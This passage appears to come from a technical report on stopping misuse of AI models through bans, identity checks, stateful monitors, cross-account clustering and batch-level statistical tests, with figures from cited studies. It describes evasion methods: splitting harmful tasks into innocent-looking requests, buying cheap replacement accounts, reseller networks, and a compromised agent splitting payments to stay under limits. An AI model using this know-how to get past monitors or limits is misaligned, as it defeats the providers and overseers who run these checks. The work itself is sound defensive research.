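| 1 hour | 24.6% | 54.4% |
| 8 hours | 62.7% | 99.3% |
| 24 hours | 92.5% | over 99.9% |

At one attempt a minute, a one-hour delay also reduces the average number of accounts needed for a first success from six to fewer than two.

Because human review takes time, a provider can restrict an account as soon as the evidence passes a threshold and leave the permanent decision to a reviewer. OpenAI's cybersecurity checks, for example, can limit access to a model while the company reviews the activity. An honest user flagged by mistake then loses some hours or days of access rather than the account.

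OpenAI's safety checks for developers instead allow seven days after a warning. An organisation that made ten attempts a day over that period, at a miss rate of 1%, would have a 50.5% chance of at least one success. The delay gives an otherwise honest business time to find the offender, who may be one of its customers.

### The price of another account

If an account costs A and an attempt costs c, the average cost of one success is

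A × (s + d)/s + c/s

Bans contribute only to the first term. If accounts are free, even a very high ban rate adds only the trouble of switching accounts.

Many websites try to limit fake accounts by sending a code to a phone number. Vendors sell ways around this check, and the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. The table applies them to the example above, assuming immediate bans, d fixed at 5% and no cost per attempt. The $200 account is invented for comparison.

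| Account price | Cost per success at s = 1% (6 accounts) | Cost per success at s = 0.1% (51 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (UK) | $0.60 | $5.10 |
| $0.26 (US) | $1.56 | $13.26 |
| $4.93 (Japan) | $29.58 | $251.43 |
| $200 (invented) | $1,200 | $10,200 |

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in an interview reported by The Jerusalem Post. At the lower prices in the table, a ban would deter few people with a serious purpose. The researchers attribute the higher prices in Japan and Australia ($3.24) to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one.

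Prices also vary by platform, from an average of $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. These figures cover only the phone check, mostly on social media, shopping and entertainment sites, so they are a rough guide to the cost of an account at an AI company. A paid plan would add to that cost.

Platforms can raise the price by rejecting suspicious numbers. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large supplier and over 90% with another. If buyers also have to pay for failures, a 21% success rate raises the cost of each successful verification from 26 cents to $1.24, which is still a small sum.

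Some attackers use stolen accounts instead of buying their own. Several of the hacking campaigns that Anthropic describes used credentials stolen from its customers. Cutting off such an account stops the attack but also interrupts the customer's service.

### Identity checks and trusted access

An identity check limits extra accounts more than a phone check does because most people have only one legal identity. If a provider allowed one account per person and enforced the rule perfectly, the proposer in the example would have a 16.7% chance of success, compared with 83.8% with ten accounts. However, Anthropic describes criminals who got past automated identity checks on other platforms, so real checks make extra accounts harder to get without ruling them out.

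Payment details are a weaker check. They add a cost and may help the provider recognise a returning customer, but one person can hold several cards, and many employees may share one company card.

OpenAI asks for much more from people who want its least restricted security tools. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme go through a government ID check, further identity checks and an assessment of signals such as the security of their device. Members must also log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. This makes their accounts harder to steal, which matters because an attacker who stole one would gain both the member's access and their good record.

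OpenAI's cybersecurity guide says that approval for Daybreak Blue, the programme's tier for defensive work, covers a specific person or service, workspace or project, model and product. Daybreak Red, another tier, requires separate approval. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes stronger verification and account controls for authorised offensive testing, such as trying to break into a client's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra's most advanced security capabilities would go first to a group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue.

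Trusted access gives security researchers a way to get the answers they need, so the provider can make the filter on ordinary accounts refuse more, which lowers s. Verified users also have more to lose from a ban, because they cannot simply apply again under another name. OpenAI continues to monitor them, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card says that those who often seek harmful functions can lose access to the model.

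Anthropic reached a similar conclusion for biology. In two of its cases, researchers used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to medicines or weapons, and the classifier allowed most of it by design. Anthropic argues that a classifier cannot reliably tell what such a user intends, and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. But checking who users are does not establish their intent either. The researchers in both cases were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. Those running such a programme also have to assess the project, the institution and how the work develops.

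### What enforcement costs honest users

Successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrongful bans. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, equal to 0.37% of all bans in that period. The true share is probably higher, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and some valid appeals fail. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The comparison is also approximate because some of the appeals concern bans from the previous period.

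Even careful reviewers will ban many honest people if honest users greatly outnumber malicious ones. In the earlier example of clustered refusals, about 2,500 honest people and 73 malicious ones in a population of a million were flagged after three refusals in a row. If reviewers banned 2% of the flagged honest people and 90% of the malicious ones, they would ban 50 honest people and 66 malicious ones. An appeal should therefore go to a different reviewer who can consider new evidence, such as proof of the user's job.

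**Shared accounts.** A company that builds a product on a model may send requests from thousands of customers through a single account. OpenAI lets developers attach an identifier to each customer's requests so that OpenAI can restrict one customer without restricting the rest. Without those identifiers, the whole organisation can lose access because of one customer's suspicious security activity. Blocking an identifier works only if the developer keeps the blocked customer from opening a new account. In its biology and chemistry enforcement, OpenAI cannot currently lift a block on an individual identifier, so a mistaken block is hard to correct.

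**Data that the provider does not keep.** Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their conversations, so reviewers have no earlier conversations to read. OpenAI blocks suspicious security requests from these customers one at a time, but still restricts their access if enough accumulate. It can evidently keep a count without keeping the text, but a reviewer with only a count cannot tell a persistent attacker from a defender whose work keeps triggering the filter. In the chikungunya case, a service with zero data retention hid the content of the platform's requests from Anthropic.

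**Privacy.** Enforcement means that employees may read other customers' private conversations and that records may be kept long after a conversation ends. OpenAI says it limits what reviewers can see and holds them to confidentiality rules. Governments can also ask for stored records. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data in both cases. It received 20 requests for other records, covering 55 accounts, and provided data in seven cases. These numbers are small, but keeping records longer exposes more of each user's history to future requests.

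A provider can reduce this exposure by deleting full conversations sooner than its records of violations. To keep a strike count, it needs only the dates and categories of confirmed violations. It needs the full conversation only until the appeal is over, unless the law or an investigation requires it to keep the conversation longer.

Identity checks shut out people who lack the right documents, whatever their intentions. When OpenAI introduced verification for organisations that wanted its latest models, Forrester expected developers to need government photo ID from a permitted country (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). An independent researcher with no accepted ID, or no institution to vouch for them, may not qualify. Security keys add an expense.

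One way to limit the harm is to require these checks only for the riskiest capabilities. Members of OpenAI's security programme who do not set up a passkey return to standard access and can still use ChatGPT. OpenAI also acknowledged in its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex that the programme might not suit everyone, and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would spare honest users restrictions on their whole account, but if the new checks kept no record of earlier requests, a persistent proposer could again retry without risking a ban.

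## Detecting a harmful task split across one user's requests

Attempt caps, escalation and strikes all take effect only after a rejection or a flag. If a user divides a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable, the filter approves them all, and the user completes the task without a single rejection.

A proposer who retries needs one approval out of many attempts, whereas a split task needs approval for every piece. The filter doesn't recognise the pieces as harmful, so it rejects each one only at the false block rate, the rate at which it blocks harmless requests. If that rate is 1%, all seven pieces of a task pass on the first try 93.2% of the time. An honest person who submits seven requests has the same chance of having none rejected.

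In practice, the individual requests are not always so innocuous. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested models on 50 biology questions chosen because safety-trained models refuse them. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the questions when asked directly, but 48% of the narrower requests derived from them. Using those answers, a much weaker model got up to 50.6% of the questions right, though some of its correct answers were guesses because the questions were multiple choice. GPT-5 still withheld an answer to about half of the narrower requests, so a rejection counter would have recorded some rejections in this test, but refusals in biology are weak evidence of misuse.

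To detect a harmful task split into requests that were each approved, the system needs a stateful monitor, which considers earlier requests when judging a new one. The simplest kind adds up a quantity across requests, and more elaborate ones read the earlier requests.

### Limits on totals

Kodathala and colleagues tested a limit on totals with a compromised agent that tried to move 500 dollars by making ten payments of 50 dollars to a known payee. Each payment was small enough to need no approval. Without the limit, the attack succeeded in every trial under every approval design. It never succeeded when the gateway (the software that carries out the agent's actions) also enforced the limit described earlier of five actions or 200 dollars per 600 seconds.

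An agent that crosses this limit needs new approval, even if the user has already permitted similar actions. The first four payments, totaling 200 dollars, can still go out before the limit applies. Whether the remaining six go out depends on the simulated approver. Anthropic's testers let 86.4% of dangerous commands through. If each of the six payments needed its own approval, someone who approved payments at that rate would approve all six 42% of the time.

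As with limits on rejections, a short window controls the rate of spending more than the total. An agent that spends just under 200 dollars in each of the day's 144 windows never triggers the limit, but its daily total is just under 28,800 dollars. Enforcing limits over longer windows at the same time fixes this. The daily and monthly limits in this table are invented for illustration.

| Limits in force | Most an agent can spend in 30 days without a fresh approval |
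|---|---|
| $200 in ten minutes | about $864,000 |
| The same, plus $500 a day | $15,000 |
| The same, plus $2,000 in 30 days | $2,000 |

Longer windows also catch more ordinary activity. An agent that spends 80 dollars a day on a household's shopping would reach the monthly limit after 25 days and then need approval for every purchase. Limits for longer windows should reflect what the user normally spends. Limits should also vary by type of action. Five actions in ten minutes is generous for payments, but a coding agent that edits one file a minute would constantly exceed that limit.

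The total must also be stored where the agent cannot reset it. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for purchases by agents, a user can set a budget for a series of purchases. Kodathala and colleagues found that the reference software applies the budget to the running total only if the developer saves and adds up the earlier payments. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget both pass, even if together they exceed it.

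Banks in the United States have a similar problem with cash. They must report cash transactions of more than 10,000 dollars to the government, and a customer could avoid a report by splitting a large deposit into smaller ones. The regulations therefore require a bank to add up the cash it knows one person has deposited on the same business day, at any branch, before applying the threshold. For example, three deposits of 4,000 dollars on one day lead to a report. Banks add up withdrawals separately.

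The daily total leaves the same gap as the ten-minute window, because someone who deposits 9,000 dollars every business day never passes the 10,000 dollar threshold. US law also makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, and banks have to report suspected splitting even when no day's total exceeds the threshold. Passing the threshold only triggers a report, so a shopkeeper with a busy week can still deposit the takings. An agent system can likewise set a low limit if crossing it only prompts a review.

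All of these rules work by adding something up, such as dollars, deleted files or exported records, but requests for information often have nothing to add up. Ten questions about chemistry may be for a student's homework or for a dangerous plan, and the only way to tell is by their content.

### Rereading the conversation

One kind of monitor rereads the whole conversation after each new message. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a version called lightweight sequential monitors, which used small, cheap models. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi rebuilt nine of the prompts for these monitors in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) and compared them with other designs.

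Their test used 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless counterparts from Chen's work, already divided into requests. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. A language model, Gemma 4, played the agent carrying out the requests and also invented the results of its tool calls. In a harder version, the researchers inserted harmless requests between the harmful ones.

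After each new message of the kind it judges, a monitor receives the material in the table's first column, writes a few sentences of reasoning and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. With Gemma as the monitor, the researchers averaged five such scores. The system flags the conversation when the average reaches a threshold set to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful tasks flagged | First flag in time |
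|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message only | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| All user and tool messages so far | Whether they suggest a harmful goal (a 2025 prompt) | 94.4% | 13.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of the requests together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation so far | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations that a first model picks from the conversation | How suspicious the quotations are | 93.2% | 49.5% |

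Reading the history cut the share of missed tasks from 21.6% to 4.4%. The monitor without history still did surprisingly well, probably because many of these tasks include a step that looks harmful once the agent carries it out. Without the history, a task whose steps all looked innocent would be harder to catch. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found similarly high detection in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, which tested computer-security tasks divided within one conversation. A monitor that read the conversation caught essentially all of them, on average while the agent was still gaining access to the target, with false alarms in 5% of sessions.

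The last column of the table counts a first flag only if it comes after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieves the goal. In one example of 72 messages, that period runs from message 25 to message 68. Most of the flags that don't count came too early, some only slightly. For example, the monitor that judges the intent of the requests often flagged the user's message just before the agent committed to a harmful step. An early flag still prevents the harm, so the monitors are more useful to a defender than the percentages alone would indicate. But the researchers found that early flags often concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and a sanction would be hard to justify on that evidence. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the best threshold using the test data. With thresholds fixed in advance,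 Gemma's timing scores were about 12 percentage points lower on average.

A false alarm rate of 10% is too high for any automatic penalty. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a harmful split task, the best monitor in the table would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for every real case. Ordinary conversations may set off fewer alarms than the test's harmless tasks, which resembled the harmful ones. Even so, this monitor is better suited to selecting cases for a second reviewer than to triggering penalties.

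The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent had refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent declined at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. The researchers count these flags as errors because no harm followed. They are errors if a flag ends the conversation, but a system that tracks attempts should record refused harmful requests and mark them as refusals.

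The researchers point out that good results on this benchmark do not show how well a monitor would perform against someone trying to avoid it. In addition, a single model wrote all the conversations, and language models, not people, marked where the harm in the split tasks began.

### What rereading costs

A monitor that judges each message alone reads a conversation once. One that rereads everything after each message reads one message, then two, then three. For N messages of equal length, the total is

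1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) / 2

A monitor that rereads the conversation so far after every message would read 2,628 messages over a 72-message conversation, 36.5 times as many as if it read each message once. If half the messages were the agent's and the monitor judged only after those, it would read about half as much.

Small models can keep the cost down. On split tasks, monitors that reread the conversation kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a two-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a laptop. With the larger Gemma model, the AUC was 0.960. The AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

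Scoring each message once and averaging the scores would take even less computation, but an average doesn't capture how the messages are connected. Ten unrelated questions that are each slightly risky can have the same average as ten steps of one plan. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis for the conclusion that a single averaged score is inherently insufficient.

Designs also differ in when they act. *THRD* (2026) checks whether the earlier turns are progressing towards something harmful. After the user receives each answer, it also checks that answer for material that might help with later harm, and uses the result at the next turn. *THRD* argues that a single answer rarely causes all the harm. The delay matters most at the end of a task, when the user may not need another turn. TurnGate, another design that *Cognitive Firewall* describes, checks each proposed answer together with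 the history and blocks the first one that would enable the harm, so the user has to wait for the check before every answer.

### Following the agent's actions

A monitor can evaluate an agent's sequence of actions as well as the words of the request. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, only the agent's earlier steps revealed the problem, so the monitor has to consider those steps when it evaluates the latest one.

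Pramod and colleagues compared two monitors that both read the whole conversation. One judged the intent of the requests and the other judged the agent's current action. On split tasks their AUCs were almost the same, at 0.960 and 0.952 respectively. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged requests fell to 0.521, which is close to chance, while the one that judged actions reached 0.985. A provider that can run only one of them should therefore choose the one that judges actions, because it is nearly as good at detecting split tasks and also detects prompt injection.

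A longer history is not always enough to detect a split task. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several sets of code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, while the one that caught it kept track of suspicious signs as they built up. A monitor rereading a long record may miss a few relevant details among thousands of ordinary ones, whereas a running record of suspicious steps keeps those details together.

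Action monitoring is less useful for a chatbot that only answers questions. The harmful product is the answers, so the monitor has to judge their text.

### Keeping a record across conversations

A conversation-level monitor starts over with each new conversation, so it can miss harmful projects that look ordinary within any single one. Brown and colleagues' 2025 paper describes people who used language models to apply for jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as many honest applicants do. A monitor can detect the pattern only by comparing requests from different occasions.

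The paper tests a monitor that works at the level of the user. Its inputs are all the prompts a user has sent, whichever conversation they came from. It works in three steps:

1. A classifier scores each prompt for harmfulness on its own.
2. The system keeps up to 30 of the user's highest-scoring prompts and discards the rest from the record.
3. At each new request, a second model reads the saved prompts, ordered from most to least suspicious, and judges whether the user is pursuing something harmful.

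If the answer is yes, the system refuses the user's later requests.

Saving the highest-scoring prompts works better than saving the latest ones. If a user has sent 400 prompts and 20 belong to a harmful project, the latest 30 would contain one or two of those 20 on average. If the classifier ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one 76% of the time, as in this study, the 30 highest-scoring prompts would contain about six. That estimate assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of the same width.

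The researchers built the test from biology questions and gave each simulated user between 10 and 400 prompts. Some of the harmful users' prompts came from questions that safety-trained models refuse, and all the other prompts came from questions that models answer without objection. Harmless users therefore asked about biology too, which made the test harder than if they had asked about unrelated topics. But the researchers drew the prompts at random, so the histories lacked the continuity of a real project, which might have helped the monitor.

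The table shows the AUC for judging single prompts and for judging users from their saved record. The last two columns show estimates of how many harmful users the second method would catch at two false alarm rates, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Model that judges | Single prompt | User's record | Caught at 10% false alarms | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on similar attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 | 44% | 12% |
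| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.71 | 0.86 | 60% | 21% |

The larger model gained much more from the record, even though it was worse at judging single prompts. Recognising a pattern among 30 prompts apparently requires greater general ability than recognising one suspicious prompt. Both models are now old, and a current model might do better.

At these rates, the design should not lock users out by itself. If one user in 10,000 is malicious and the false alarm rate is 1%, even the better model would flag about 480 honest people for every malicious one it caught. False alarms rose when most of a user's prompts were harmless. The researchers also report that an attacker who adapts to the defence can still weaken it considerably. A flag could justify a closer look at the account or a stricter filter on its next requests.

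Each request takes little computing, since it needs only one score and one call to a model that reads at most 31 prompts, however long the user's history is. The stored data is also small, but it is more sensitive than a record of rejections because it includes the accepted requests that look worst out of context. Someone who asked about poisons for a novel and about drug overdoses for a sick relative might have both questions on file for as long as the account exists. An expiry date would limit the harm to that person, but it would also delete the early requests of a harmful project carried out slowly.

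The monitor also needs a way to link the prompts to one user. If the user sends the pieces through accounts that the provider has not connected, each account has a short record that looks harmless.

### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude Code in a cyber espionage campaign. According to the 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues, the campaign had about thirty targets around the world. The attackers' own software coordinated the work from outside Claude. It gave Claude tasks that looked small and innocent, such as mapping a system or checking whether login details worked, which security staff do every day to protect their own networks.

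Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. Brown and colleagues (2025) add that the attackers carried information from one session to the next, and that Anthropic banned the accounts involved as part of its response. The case shows that investigating across sessions can find a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. It does not show that this can prevent the damage, because the investigation can begin only after the attackers have done some of their work.

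A limit on the number of organisations whose systems one account examines might have helped here. Software can count them, and thirty is far more than a company's own security staff would normally need to examine. Firms that test security for many clients would also exceed the limit, so exceeding it would have to trigger a check that the clients had given permission, rather than a ban. Whether the limit worked would also depend on how many accounts the attackers used, and according to the 2025 paper, Anthropic did not say how the activity was spread across accounts.

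## Detecting coordinated attempts across many accounts

Account records and user-level monitors miss a campaign that a proposer spreads over many accounts. To detect it, the provider has to look for patterns in traffic pooled across all its users.

### The account networks disclosed in February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of running three campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, a technique known as distillation. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or roughly 670 each. Over a month, that would be 22 a day per account, which a busy honest user might easily reach.

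| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, timing that fitted the company's product plans |

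Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Many of the prompts looked harmless on their own. One type was an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst. It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

The companies allegedly bought access from resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One reseller operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. The provider therefore has to identify the network as a whole.

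Fortune (2026) reported these claims as allegations. Anthropic published totals and the kinds of evidence it used, but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its attribution. It also did not say how many unrelated customers its methods linked by mistake.

### Linking accounts by payment, timing and network data

A provider can turn such clues into groups of accounts in four steps:

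1. Record each account's payment details, IP addresses and request times, hashed where possible.
2. Find pairs of accounts that share a feature few other accounts have.
3. Add up the evidence for each pair, and link the pairs that pass a threshold.
4. Treat each connected group of accounts as one possible campaign.

The threshold has to be high because there are so many pairs. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If 1,000 of the accounts belong to one network, about 500,000 of those pairs lie within it, so the odds that a random pair does are about one to a million. Suppose that 60% of the pairs within the network share a payment card, compared with one in 100,000 other pairs. By Bayes' rule, a shared card multiplies the odds by 60,000, but the chance that both accounts belong to the network is still only 5.7%. If 60% also share an IP address, compared with one in 1,000 other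 pairs, sharing both raises the chance to 97%.

That calculation treats the clues as independent. Colleagues may share both a company card and an office network, so for them the second clue adds very little evidence.

Unrelated accounts can also be active at the same time, because people in one time zone work similar hours and many scheduled programs start on the hour. The provider should therefore compare each pair's overlap with that of other accounts that have the same daily rhythm. Assuming random activity instead would exaggerate the evidence of coordination. Two accounts that are each active in 20 random minutes of the day would overlap in 0.3 minutes on average, so an overlap of 15 minutes would look like very strong evidence.

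One wrong link can also merge a harmful network with a large group of honest customers, because if account A is linked to B and B to C, all three end up in the same group. A group formed this way therefore justifies a closer review rather than an automatic ban.

### Clustering requests by content

A careful proposer may leave no shared card or address, but the requests still serve one goal and may resemble each other. The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues describes a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive:

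1. An ordinary monitor reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score.
2. An encoder turns the conversation into a vector. The system compares this vector with the centre of each existing cluster, then adds the conversation to the nearest cluster or starts a new one.
3. Each cluster keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates.
4. If the new request scores fairly high, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to enough, a second model reads the request together with the suspicious earlier ones. It then allows or refuses the request.

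Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. If a million conversations form 10,000 clusters, each request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second model processes only about 1% of requests, so the rest have almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless coding and web conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

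| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both levels of harmless traffic, but the monitor caught fewer campaigns when there was more of it. Even the harder test had far more harmful traffic than a provider would normally expect. It had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so refusing 1.47% of the harmless ones means about 400 wrongful refusals. A more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of campaigns and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many.

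Clustering can also catch ordinary retries. Six testers with full access to the design attacked successive versions for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to weaken it, which the researchers used to improve the final version. The testers tended to reuse variations of the same request after switching accounts, so clustering grouped attempts that an account-level counter would have counted separately.

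Honest people can also form clusters. A class of students may send the same homework question, and a popular app may put the same instructions in front of every customer's request. Similarity alone does not show harm, so the second model has to judge whether the requests in a cluster are harmful when taken together.

### Testing a whole batch against normal traffic

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. Here, one set is a batch of new requests and the other is a sample of traffic that the provider believes is harmless. The test can detect an unusual mixture even if no single request stands out, but it doesn't identify which requests in the batch are harmful.

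Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use this method to detect attempts to copy a model. Their detector turns every request into a vector and calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = average similarity within the reference sample + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

If both sets come from the same kind of traffic, requests are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. The detector averages this value over 20 reference samples. It needs no examples of attacks. It sets its threshold by comparing harmless batches with each other and taking the value that 95% of those comparisons stay below.

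The researchers tested batches of 1,500 requests from 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic. The detector caught 59.0% of batches in which attack requests made up 5% of the traffic, 93.7% at 10%, and all of them at 25% or more. It flagged 0.3% of harmless batches, well below the 5% that might be expected from the threshold, probably because an average over 20 samples varies less than the single comparisons used to set it. One competing method caught 70.5% of batches with 5% attack requests but also flagged 14.2% of harmless batches.

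Much of the normal traffic came from collections of one kind of text, such as film reviews or news articles. A chatbot's users ask about many more subjects, so an attack may be harder to distinguish from their traffic. An attacker who adapts can also lower the detection rate, although in the one case Liu and colleagues tested, this made the copied model less accurate.

The detector also needs a reference sample free of attack traffic. In a separate run, adding 1% attack traffic to the reference cut detection at the 5% level from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% attack traffic in the reference, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless batches. If a provider updates its reference automatically, traffic from a slow campaign could therefore enter the reference and count as normal.

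An audit needs many harmless batches to confirm a low false alarm rate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares an MMD detector with other defences but sets aside only four harmless batches to measure false alarms, so a single alarm would give a rate of 25%. A tester would need about 1,000 independent harmless batches without an alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%.

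*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies the idea to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Its test compares the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Like the MMD detector, the test needs only an attack-free reference sample. It also identifies which features of the hidden states differ, which gives a reviewer a place to start.

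On the llama3-jailbreaks dataset, the paper reports significantly better detection than with standard two-sample tests. The jailbreaks fell into two groups that differed from normal traffic in almost unrelated ways. One group wrapped the request in an elaborate scenario, and the other asked more directly. A detector that looked for only one of these differences could therefore miss the other group.

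### Why batches have to be narrow

Suppose that on some feature, normal requests have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while attack requests have an average of 1 and the same spread. In a batch of n requests that includes m attack requests, the expected total is m. The total also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of √n. The strength of the signal is therefore

m / √n

Fifty attack requests in a batch of 10,000 produce a signal of 0.5, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. If the batch has only 100 requests, the same 50 produce a signal of 5, which would almost never occur by chance.

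Smaller batches mean more tests, and false alarms add up over many tests just as false rejections do over many proposals. To keep the chance of any false alarm at most 5%, the provider can divide 5% by the number of batches and allow each test only that chance of a false alarm. The table applies this to 10,000 requests, assuming all 50 attack requests fall into one batch.

| Batch size | Number of batches | Signal | Threshold | Chance of detection |
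|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.64 | 13% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 1.0 | 2.24 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 2.58 | 16% |
| 400 | 25 | 2.5 | 2.88 | 35% |
| 100 | 100 | 5.0 | 3.29 | 96% |

Narrow batches are more likely to detect the attack here, despite the stricter threshold. But with a million batches, the threshold rises to 5.3, and the chance of detecting the 50 attack requests in a batch of 100 falls to 37%.

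The provider has to divide traffic so that a campaign's requests stay together, for example by payment network or reseller. Dividing it at random would not help, because each batch of 100 would contain half an attack request on average. If the provider groups requests by content and then tests their content, almost every batch will look abnormal, because the grouping made the requests alike. The provider can avoid this by using harmless traffic grouped in the same way to set the threshold for flagging a batch.

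Liu and colleagues found that larger batches improved detection. On five of their traffic combinations, detection at a 10% attack share rose from 4.8% with 100 requests to 93.6% with 1,500. This is consistent with the table because their larger batches also contained more attack requests. If attack requests make up a fixed share p of a batch of n requests, the signal is p√n, which grows with batch size. MMD follows the same pattern, since its expected value is proportional to p² and its random variation to 1/n, so their ratio grows with p²n, the square of the signal. Larger batches therefore improve detection when they bring in more of the campaign, but adding only other people's requests makes it worse.

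Changes in normal traffic, for example during exams or after a product launch, can hide a tiny share of attack traffic that a large enough batch would otherwise reveal. If the average of a feature drifts by 0.01 standard deviations from week to week, a campaign has to make up more than about 1% of the batch to stand out, whatever the batch size. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be 0.015% of a batch of one billion.

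### When the provider cannot link the accounts

Some monitors are designed to work without account information. *TwinGate* (2026) searches all users' traffic for earlier requests with a similar purpose, and uses its decisions about them to help judge the new request. It outperformed three other defences in its developers' tests. In a later test by some of the same researchers, however, the settings that blocked at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help as the attacks also blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated requests.

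In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that no policy that rarely blocks honest users can stop decomposition attacks if the provider can neither link the attacker's accounts nor tell the attacker's requests from honest ones, and the attacker can retry after a block. A provider can change these conditions by making identities more reliable, making new ones harder to obtain, or getting evidence from other sources.

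A provider that can recognise returning honest users can refuse sensitive help to unfamiliar accounts while blocking few honest requests. Sun and colleagues calculated the share of honest requests that would be blocked for 91 harmful programming tasks, assuming that the provider knows exactly what each request would contribute and that attackers get one attempt. If honest users who needed the same help used familiar accounts, the provider could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of their requests. If they also used new accounts, it had to block 17.5%.

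Retries help attackers even in the favourable case. If the provider blocks 1% of those honest requests, attackers succeed 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. A provider that can recognise its users therefore still needs to cap attempts. It could enforce the cap with privacy-preserving credentials, which can let a service check that a person is within a limit without learning who the person is.

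A provider can make banned accounts harder to replace by charging more for new ones, checking identity or requiring a waiting period. If new accounts had to wait 30 days for sensitive features, a banned user would lose a month or have to prepare replacements in advance. Honest newcomers would have to wait too, so the provider should limit the rule to the riskiest features. Exceptions also need checks. Anthropic says fraudulent accounts most often came through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification there.

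A campaign may also be spread over several providers, which can detect it more easily by sharing signals. Just Security reports that three leading US developers disclosed large-scale efforts to copy their models in February 2026, and that OpenAI had told a congressional committee about DeepSeek employees getting around its access restrictions. Suppose three providers each receive 100 requests, 30 of them from the same campaign. Each provider alone has a signal of 3, but if they pool their data, they have 90 attack requests in 300 and a signal of 5.2.

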